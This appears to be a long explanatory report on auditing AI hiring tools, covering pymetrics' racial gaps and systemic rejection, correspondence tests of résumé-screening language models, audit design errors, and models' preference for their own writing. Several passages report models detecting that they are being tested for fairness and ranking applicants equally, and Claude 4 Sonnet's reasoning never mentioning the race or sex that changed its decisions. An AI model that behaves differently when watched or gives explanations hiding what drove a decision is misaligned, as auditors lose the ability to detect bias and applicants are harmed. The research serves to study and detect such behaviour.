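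Auditors do have a reason to pool positions, because many attract too few applicants to test separately. More than half of the 1,746 positions were excluded from the analysis for Black applicants. Even a minimum of 30 applicants is low. If 15 White and 15 Black people apply and the tool selects nine of the White applicants, the gap is statistically significant only if it selects three or fewer of the Black applicants, and the correction for multiple testing requires an even larger gap. An auditor could publish the pooled ratio alongside the number of positions that fail and the share of each group's applications that go to those positions.

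### Why the gaps might arise

Nobody has established why the models produced these gaps. Pymetrics' games don't ask for a name, race or sex, and the company adjusted its models to satisfy the four-fifths rule before releasing them. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk-taking by having people pop balloons, and she says that someone living near the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also notes that pymetrics trained each model on the client's current employees, who may not have been very diverse.

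The players on whom pymetrics tested its models before release may also have been unrepresentative of real applicants, and the 2020 audit of its code did not resolve this question. A model could satisfy the rule for earlier players in general but fail it for people applying to be, say, financial analysts.

### Rejected from every position

Systemic rejection is the rejection of one applicant from every position to which that applicant applied. Some people will have this experience through bad luck, so Bommasani and colleagues estimated how common it would be if each position's decisions were independent. For each applicant, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions she had applied to. They then averaged the results across everyone with the same number of applications:

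expected systemic rejection = average of (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the selection rates of the k positions a person applies to. If two positions each reject 40% of applicants and the decisions are independent, 16% of the people who apply to both would be rejected from both. If both positions used the same model and the same game results, that share would be 40%.

Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, compared with roughly 0.02% under the same assumptions. Rejection rates varied between positions, so the true expected figures are probably somewhat higher, but the researchers found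 a significant excess at every number of applications.

The 4% figure has attracted the most attention, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

This could happen largely because Pymetrics reused game results, and twelve of the games were the same for every position. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one employer, but few people had applied to two employers with the same model. Most of the excess therefore came from different models that scored the same game results in similar ways.

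To see whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the large correspondence study of Fortune 500 firms by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022). They treated applications that shared a name and certain other traits as coming from one person. Among the invented people with four applications, 28.9% received no reply from any employer, compared with an expected 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that the excess may be distinctive to screening by one vendor.

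That conclusion seems too strong. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, and two good recruiters working independently would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Some of the excess in the pymetrics data would probably exist even if every employer had used a different vendor. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through several vendors' tools.

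The researchers also asked whether rejected applicants could have succeeded by applying elsewhere. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 people, each of whom passed at least 52 models. Because nobody applies everywhere, the researchers also simulated people applying at random to plausible jobs, meaning those that shared applicants with the jobs they had actually chosen. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In reality, 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position.

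### Why an audit of one employer would miss it

Suppose two employers receive applications from the same 100 people and each rejects 40. They might both reject the same 40 people, or they might reject 80 different people between them. Each employer's selection rate would be 60% either way, and its impact ratios could be the same too. An auditor who examined each employer separately could not tell which had happened.

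To measure how often the same person fails at different employers, an auditor would have to match applicants across those employers. Pymetrics could do this because it gave each person a unique ID, but its clients could not because they saw only their own applicants. A pooled New York audit uses records from several employers, but it reports how many applications succeeded in each group, so a reader can't tell from it how often the same person failed.

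Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data. They also want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large online platforms. They worry that their own findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily.

### The study's limits and the vendor's silence

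Most applicants didn't state their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They missed affected applicants who hadn't stated their race, as well as positions where too few applicants had. But the ratio for any given position could be too high or too low if applicants who withheld their race did better or worse than others in their group.

The study applies a US standard to a global set of applicants. Only 16% said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Some of the positions with adverse impact may therefore fall outside US law.

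Even for US jobs, the results don't establish illegal discrimination. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance, so they couldn't tell whether an employer could justify a gap or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants past the screening stage and see how they do. This would supply some of the missing evidence, but the employer would have to spend time on people its tool would have rejected.

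The data also come from one vendor and end in December 2022. Pymetrics' games are quite different from the language models employers now use to read résumés, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to those tools. But with those tools too, pooling results across jobs can hide a group's disadvantage in particular jobs.

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026), and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics either. The data agreement gave the company 30 days to review the paper before publication. The company could also have begun fixing any problems and had the paper describe its efforts, but the paper mentions none.

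### Is sharing an algorithm wrong in itself?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also co-wrote the study, argues that people whom a shared algorithm rejects everywhere could reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She favours having employers randomise some screening decisions. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing an algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose.

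The main argument is that the number of jobs doesn't change. If two firms rank three candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. One person is left without a job, as would also happen if the firms ranked the candidates differently. More varied algorithms might let more people past the first screen, but this does an applicant little good if she never gets hired.

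Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that shared algorithms are more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole racial group. A single biased algorithm could exclude a group, but separate algorithms can also leave a group jobless, even if none of them ranks the group's members last. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

The argument about jobs is persuasive on total unemployment. Bommasani and colleagues counted recommendations, and nothing in their data shows that pymetrics left more people out of work. But it also matters whether the same people keep losing. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent performance, so its rankings will change. Pymetrics' models did not, at least in the short term, because an applicant's game results stayed fixed for 330 days whatever she did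 in the meantime. If the models were right to reject her, she was probably applying for unsuitable jobs, but if they were wrong, much the same mistake counted against her at each employer.

Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously, that employers who share an algorithm also share its errors. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose quality the firms could only estimate. Firms that made separate estimates hired better people on average than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Sharing the average of the separate estimates worked best, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether real companies could combine their tools this way.

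A shared algorithm may also learn less over time. If the first few people hired from an unusual background happen to do badly, every employer may stop considering similar candidates, and nobody will discover that the early results were bad luck. With separate algorithms, some employers would probably keep hiring such candidates. Bana's random sample would help too, because employers would learn about people the tool would otherwise have screened out.

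## How are language models that screen résumés tested for bias?

Researchers mostly use the correspondence test, which social scientists developed to study discrimination by people. For a paper published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago invented applications under different names. Employers called back about 9.7% of applicants with distinctively White names and 6.5% of those with distinctively Black names (figures from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later tested 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

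To test a language model, researchers give it a résumé and a job description, ask for a score or a decision, then change the name on the résumé and ask again. This is far cheaper than sending test applications to employers, and researchers know that the model, rather than a recruiter, made the decision. They can also vary the college, a hobby, or whether a person or a model wrote the résumé.

Because the two applications are otherwise identical, differences in qualifications can't explain a gap between their results, though they can explain a gap in selection rates. In O'Sullivan's example, a perfect tool has an impact ratio of zero because only the women are qualified. That tool would pass a correspondence test, since swapping the names wouldn't change its results.

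Duke Power's high school requirement would also pass a correspondence test. The company could have treated black and white applicants with the same qualifications alike and still excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and only selection rates would have revealed that. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues therefore call the correspondence test a conservative measure of disparate impact. A program that deleted every name before scoring would pass automatically, even if it penalised something else that differs between groups.

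### A test on real teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a recorded video interview, which software transcribed. Of these applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were White and 10% were Hispanic. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate anyone.

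In one test, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript. They asked it to summarise the applicant's qualifications and then rate experience, professionalism, fit and overall suitability for hiring from 1 to 5.

The researchers first calculated impact ratios from the real applicants' hiring ratings. With a cut-off of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better, and at 3 there was little difference. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

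To separate the two explanations, they made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two sexes. This took more than changing the name at the top:

- They drew names from North Carolina's voter file and used a statistical model to pick the 20 full names that most strongly signalled each combination.
- They changed titles and pronouns throughout, including where applicants quoted pupils or colleagues talking about them.
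- They replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, chosen at random.
- They masked details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband or of the applicant's ethnic background.

The researchers then asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Most of the exceptions were weaker models that refused to answer or wrote nonsense.

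Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral, and Claude Instant, Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than White ones, though these differences were smaller in Mistral's models.

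The researchers plot these differences on a scale from about −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Even a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would be small compared with the ordinary spread of scores, but it could still make a group fail the four-fifths rule if an employer interviewed only the top 5%.

In GPT-3.5, the only model on which the researchers ran these checks, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, told the model to follow federal discrimination guidelines, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. In the version published in 2025, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the differences come from post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct biases, but they did not test this explanation.

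Removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed the impact ratios. Software could still predict race and sex fairly well from what remained, so hiding names doesn't guarantee that a model ignores identity.

### Why a well-known study found the opposite

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports a strong preference for White names in tests of three embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Recruiters can use them to search a large database for the résumés closest to a job description.

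Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 real résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés and checked whether each group appeared equally often. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men had the advantage in every comparison with Black men.

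The 85.1% figure is how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. With more than three million comparisons between résumés and job descriptions, even a modest preference could be significant in most tests.

The result also depends on how common the names are. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have responded partly to how common a name was. This makes the study weak evidence that the models respond to race itself, though a real applicant with a rare name would still be at a disadvantage.

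A name can also have more influence in embedding search. A prompted model can, at least in principle, weigh the qualifications and disregard the name, but an embedding combines the whole text into one list of numbers. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and a job title, so that the name made up more of the text, the share of tests showing significant differences between men and women rose from 63% to 85.2%.

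Names also suggest social class. *AgentFairBench*, the test of AI agents, checked what models infer from its names and found that the social class they inferred tracked the race each name was meant to signal. As *AgentFairBench* acknowledges, a gap in results between two names is a response to everything those names suggest, not only race. Employers would still have to explain such a gap, but changing the model's instructions about race might not remove it.

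### How results have changed with newer models

Gao and colleagues followed the design of the Fortune 500 study. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers prompted fourteen models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

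Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers reveal anything about bias. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White applicant succeeds, c is the number in which only the Black applicant does, and n is the number of all pairs, then:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

z = (|b − c| − 1) ÷ √(b + c)

This is McNemar's test, written so that z has the same meaning as in the test of proportions. For GPT-3.5, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024. The gap was therefore 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants, and z was about 13.6, far larger than chance would produce.

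No later model showed a significant preference for White applicants. These are five of the fourteen:

| Model | White rate minus Black rate (percentage points) | Male rate minus female rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

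The largest gap in favour of Black applicants was 3.01 points, from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, from Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in post-training. However, their evidence for the earlier generation comes from only one model, GPT-3.5, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that it favoured minority applicants, so a model's age can't be the whole explanation. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they gave it very different tasks. One asked for a written assessment of a full application, and the other asked for a single word about a short profile.

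Test results also depend on how much detail the prompt contains. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, interview rates were 6–9% higher for Black applicants than for White ones in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2% to 11%.

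The gap remained even after Karvonen and Marks removed a possible cause, the praise for diversity on Meta's careers page. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

An auditor who read only the models' explanations would have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they altered the applicant's apparent race or sex, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

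The most careful recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026), found very little bias. It tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black and White applicants at rates that differed by 0.2 percentage points, and rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher on the 5-point scale.

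To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. The method recovered the larger gaps well but not the smallest. Their results are good evidence that these models show little or no bias when they see a name on a short application. But the study used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias with simple prompts. Nobody seems to have repeated the careers-page experiment on the 2026 models, so it is unclear whether developers have fixed the bias it found.

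### When the test creates the gap

A badly designed correspondence test can find bias where there is none. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) made 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The versions differed only in a section on community activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. They asked nine open models to pick the better résumé from pairs of these versions.

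When the models had to choose one résumé from each pair, one apparent selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The gap disappeared when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, and seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal. The forced choices had mostly reflected which résumé came first and whether it contained the extra section at all. When the models scored résumés separately, scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

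The models could often identify the applicants' backgrounds, even though every résumé listed English as the only language. They were right every time when the hints were obvious, and 9% to 69% of the time when the hints were faint. So a model may recognise someone's background without changing their score.

The order of the résumés can matter more than the names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised a résumé by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found a much stronger effect in the opposite direction when they tested four open models in November. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the better of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who always put the White applicant first could mistake this order effect for racial bias, so auditors need to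 test each pair in both orders.

Some other errors are harder to notice:

- **Unequal résumés.** When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants suddenly seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. They had accidentally attached the Black names to weaker applications, and the gap vanished when they compared the same ones.
- **Too many names.** Models can give slightly different scores to the same résumé each time. The gap between the highest and lowest of six such scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, even if names have no effect. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* mistook this for substantial bias.
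- **No control.** Webster included résumés without names and found that Gemini's fast version gave one underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none. A test of only Black names against no name would have looked like racial bias.
- **Stereotyped signals.** Auditors increasingly use language models to write the test résumés. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a model told to suggest an identity may produce a caricature, and recommends that people check a sample.

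Models can also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models' answers identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. In all of those cases, the models ranked the four applicants equally. But they also gave equal rankings when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. To get useful rankings, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality and balance the names across them.

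### Auditing one decision at a time

All these tests measure averages, and a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, an August 2026 proposal by the independent researcher Jay Barach, applies the logic of the correspondence test to each real decision. The auditor scores an applicant, replaces features such as sex, race and age with those of an advantaged group, and scores the applicant again:

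shift = original score − score with the replaced features

If the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off, the protected features changed the decision.

Barach had no hiring records, so he used two public datasets: US census data, with an income above $50,000 standing in for being selected, and the COMPAS data on reoffending. He trained a simple statistical model on each and audited both models. In the census data, replacing the features changed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% of all applicants went from rejected to accepted. One rejected applicant's score would have risen from 28.1 to 66.3.

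The census model's impact ratio for women was 0.08, which shows a serious problem but not which women to reconsider. With results for each applicant, an employer could review particular rejections, and an applicant would have a specific reason to challenge hers.

The paper reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers picked people by group. These headline results are less impressive than they look, because the two scores already identify every rejection that the replacement would reverse. Reviewing only those rejections, which are 0.9% of decisions, would find all of these applicants.

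The baseline is also questionable. Giving someone the most favoured features should never lower their score, yet most of the changed decisions went from acceptance to rejection. The baseline was probably unfavourable on at least one feature, perhaps age.

Barach found a more basic limit. When he corrected every decision that the features had changed, the impact ratio for women rose only to 0.45, because education and working hours also differed between the groups. The method detects only the influence of features that the auditor has listed. Listing them is manageable for a table of census data, but Chen and Xiao found that a résumé can suggest someone's background in many ways. An auditor could still rerun each rejected applicant's résumé under several names, repeating each version to separate the effect of the name from random variation.

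Such individual differences can be large even when the average difference is zero. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one version of a surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards and found some in the opposite direction, so the cases are weak evidence of caste bias and better evidence that a name can change an applicant's score unpredictably.

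### Testing a model without knowing how the employer uses it

An outside auditor can often test the language model behind a hiring tool but not the tool itself. Such a test shows how the model responds to names under particular prompts. If a gap appears across many realistic prompts, employers have good reason to avoid the model or test it further. But the auditor can't conclude from this alone whether a particular employer's tool discriminates.

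Karvonen and Marks found that the employer's prompt could create a gap or remove one. The cut-off score matters just as much. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the applicant every time. An employer who used the yes-or-no answer would see no difference between the two résumés, while one who rejected everyone below 65 would treat them very differently. Similarly, a score gap between names affects only applicants whose scores are near the cut-off.

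Human reviewers might correct a model's biased recommendation, but Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed reviewers' decisions. An auditor who tests only the model can't know how much of its bias reaches the final decision.

Roy and colleagues therefore argue that an audit should test the whole configured system, including its prompts, rules and permissions. With a customer's account, an auditor could run the same pairs of résumés under that employer's settings and record both the scores and which résumés advance. The audit would still not cover recruiters' decisions unless recruiters review the test applications without knowing which ones are invented.

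An outside auditor without an account could send paired applications through the employer's website, as in the original field experiments. If callback rates were 9.7% and 6.5%, as they were in Boston and Chicago, the auditor would need about 1,100 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at one employer.

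## How is a model's preference for its own writing measured?

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) uses a correspondence test to measure self-preference, a language model's tendency to choose text it generated over equally good text by a person or another model. The paper was posted in August 2025, and its February 2026 revision puts the larger models' preference for their own text over human text at 67% to 82%, after controls for quality. Earlier versions give different figures, and a 2025 conference abstract by Xu and colleagues gives 68% to 92%.

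### Rewriting one part of a résumé

The researchers took 2,245 résumés that real job seekers had written before AI writing tools were common. From each one they removed the executive summary, usually a few sentences about the applicant's experience and aims. They then gave the rest to a language model and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They did this with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

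Each model then acted as a screener. It received two summaries of the same person in random order, one written by the model and one by the applicant, without the rest of the résumé or a job description. It had to answer "A" or "B" to say which candidate was stronger, and could not declare a tie. In other comparisons, another model's summary replaced the applicant's.

Both résumés contained the same facts about the applicant, but their summaries did not. One applicant had written about wanting a customer service job and being friendly and analytical. GPT-4o's replacement mentioned a degree, fluency in English and Twi, and experience as a teacher and nursing aide, all taken from the rest of the résumé. A screener who saw only the summaries would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o's. The applicants' own summaries also ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and some were probably bad.

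Xu and colleagues partly dealt with this in a further experiment, where they told the models to polish the applicant's summary while keeping every claim the same. Most of the published examples stick fairly closely to the original, though one of the smallest models added a claim about "driving business growth". This experiment is also closer to the way many applicants use AI.

### The two formulas

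The researchers adapted two fairness metrics, statistical parity and equal opportunity, by comparing sources of text instead of groups of people. The statistical-parity gap ignores quality:

gap = P(chosen | own text) − P(chosen | other text)

Since the model must choose one summary from each pair, the two probabilities add up to 1, and:

share of pairs in which the model chooses its own text = (1 + gap) ÷ 2

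A gap of 82% therefore means that the model picked its own text about 91 times in 100, and a gap of 67% means about 83 times. Some accounts misreport these gaps. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) calls them "rates", and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) says that models favoured their own résumés 67–82% of the time.

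The equal-opportunity gap considers only the better summary in each pair:

gap = P(chosen | own text, better) − P(chosen | other text, better)

Suppose people prefer the model's summary in 20 pairs and the applicant's in 10. If the model agrees with them in all 20 of the first group but only 4 of the second, the gap is 100% − 40%, or 60 percentage points. A model that always agreed with people would have a gap of zero, even if both nearly always preferred the model's text.

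To find out which summaries were better, the researchers recruited 18 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people judged each of six comparisons, such as GPT-4o's summaries against the applicants', and each person judged 30 pairs. They rated both summaries in a pair on qualities such as clarity and conciseness, then chose the better one without knowing who had written either. Their task differed from the models' because they could open the full résumé and had to decide which summary represented it better.

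Thirty pairs per comparison is very few. For Llama 3.3 70B judging its own summaries against GPT-4o's, the estimated gap is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from −22% to 47%. An earlier version of the paper gave almost the same estimate with an interval of 12.4% to 13.4%, which was far too narrow for so little data.

The main results therefore come from a statistical model, a conditional logistic regression, that used all 2,245 pairs:

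log-odds of choosing own text = β₁ + β₂ × (difference in style) + β₃ × (difference in automated scores)

The style measures include word count, sentence length, punctuation, parts of speech and how confident or analytical the writing sounds. The automated scores, such as BLEU and BERTScore, measure how closely a summary matches the rest of the résumé. β₁ is the preference for the model's own text that remains when the two summaries have the same style measures and scores. It converts to a gap as follows:

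gap = (e^β₁ − 1) ÷ (e^β₁ + 1)

For GPT-4o, β₁ is 2.305, so the odds of choosing its own text are about 10 to 1 and the gap is 82%.

These controls are a weak substitute for human judgement because none measures whether a summary makes a good case for the candidate. For some models, the regression also relies on very few cases in which the model chose the applicant's summary. GPT-4o did so in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs, so the estimate of how it would choose between equally good summaries depends heavily on those few pairs.

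### Results against human writing

| Model choosing | Gap before controls | Gap after controls | Own text chosen, per 100 pairs, after controls | Gap after controls, polished summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 82% | 91 | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 79% | 89 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 78% | 89 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 72% | 86 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 68% | 84 | 54% |
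| GPT-4-turbo | 93% | 67% | 83 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 28% | 64 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 12% | 56 | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3% | −1% | 49 | −6% |

The six larger models strongly preferred their own summaries to those written by applicants. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when human annotators preferred the applicant's.

The gaps are smaller for polished summaries, and GPT-4o's falls from 82% to 49%, so extra facts may explain a good part of the original result. But with a gap of 49%, GPT-4o would still choose its own version about 74 times in 100, so wording alone seems to matter a lot when the model is given nothing else.

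### Results against other models

The results are much less consistent when both summaries come from language models. A negative gap means that the model preferred its competitor's writing.

| Model choosing | Competitor | Gap before controls | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | −18% |
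| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 5% (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 2% | −3% (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7% | 2% (not significant) |

GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries even more strongly than DeepSeek-V3 did, although DeepSeek-V3 appears to be the most self-preferring of the three models. If two models both rate one model's writing as better, that model will appear to favour itself and the other will appear to undervalue its own writing.

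Averaging the two gaps for each pair of models roughly removes this shared opinion. If DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both rate DeepSeek-V3's summaries higher by q, and each also favours its own text by s, DeepSeek-V3's gap will be q + s and GPT-4o's will be −q + s. The average is s. For this pair, s is about −6% before controls and −3% after them, so there is no sign of self-preference. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, it is 23% before controls and 1% after. Only DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still have a sizeable s after controls, at 9%.

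The models' shared preferences are even clearer for the polished summaries. Before controls, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own versions to GPT-4o's by 52%, and Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own by 60%. GPT-4o also preferred each of these models' versions to its own, by about 49% in both cases.

### Self-preference or a liking for AI prose?

Xu and colleagues never asked a model to choose between an applicant's summary and one by a different model, which would help explain why models preferred their own summaries to human ones. GPT-4o chose its own summaries over the applicants' 99% of the time, but it chose DeepSeek-V3's over its own about 70% of the time. It would probably have chosen DeepSeek-V3's over the applicants' nearly every time too. If so, most of what the paper calls self-preference is a preference for AI prose, and an applicant would gain about as much from using any good model as from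 using the employer's.

Models seem to have such a preference outside hiring too. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products and between academic papers, using descriptions written by people or by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the AI descriptions. The researchers also asked people to choose, because a preference that people share may only mean that the AI text is better. They worry that AI agents could discriminate against humans in general.

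Researchers who think models favour their own text have proposed two main explanations. One is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell, at least implicitly, which text it wrote. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, and that fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) strengthened both tendencies.

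The other explanation is familiarity. A model generates text by predicting what comes next, so its own writing is usually easy for it to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(each word | the words before it))

Lower perplexity means that a text is more predictable to a model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that models favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. That preference would help applicants who happened to write like the employer's model as well as those who used it, whereas a preference based on the model recognising its own writing would help only those who used it.

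Recent evidence for self-recognition is somewhat better, though none of it comes from hiring. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had models mark answers against lists of criteria and calculated a ratio that exceeds 1 when they favour their own. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be about 1 among answers the model found equally predictable. Among the most predictable answers, it was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health questions, so familiarity might explain the health result but not the programming one. When models recognised a programming answer as their own, the ratio was 1.88.

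*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the stylistic clues a model could use to recognise its own work by having models make selections instead of writing text. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, self-preference was no longer statistically significant. Bias returned when they added labels. Judges gave their own selections an average score of 5.16 when the label was correct and 4.60 when it attributed them to another model. Résumés seldom say which model wrote them, so the effect of labels probably matters little for applicants.

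### A stricter control

Some of these results may occur because models are often bad judges. A model that can't solve a maths problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, including its own. Researchers who count how often it chooses its own wrong answers will then mistake poor judging for self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases in which a judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how often the judge voted for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one by a third model and asked again:

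self-preference = P(votes for its own inferior answer) − P(votes for another model's inferior answer)

They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% remained of the self-preference that the original methods measured. For example, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior responses to general instructions about 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior responses.

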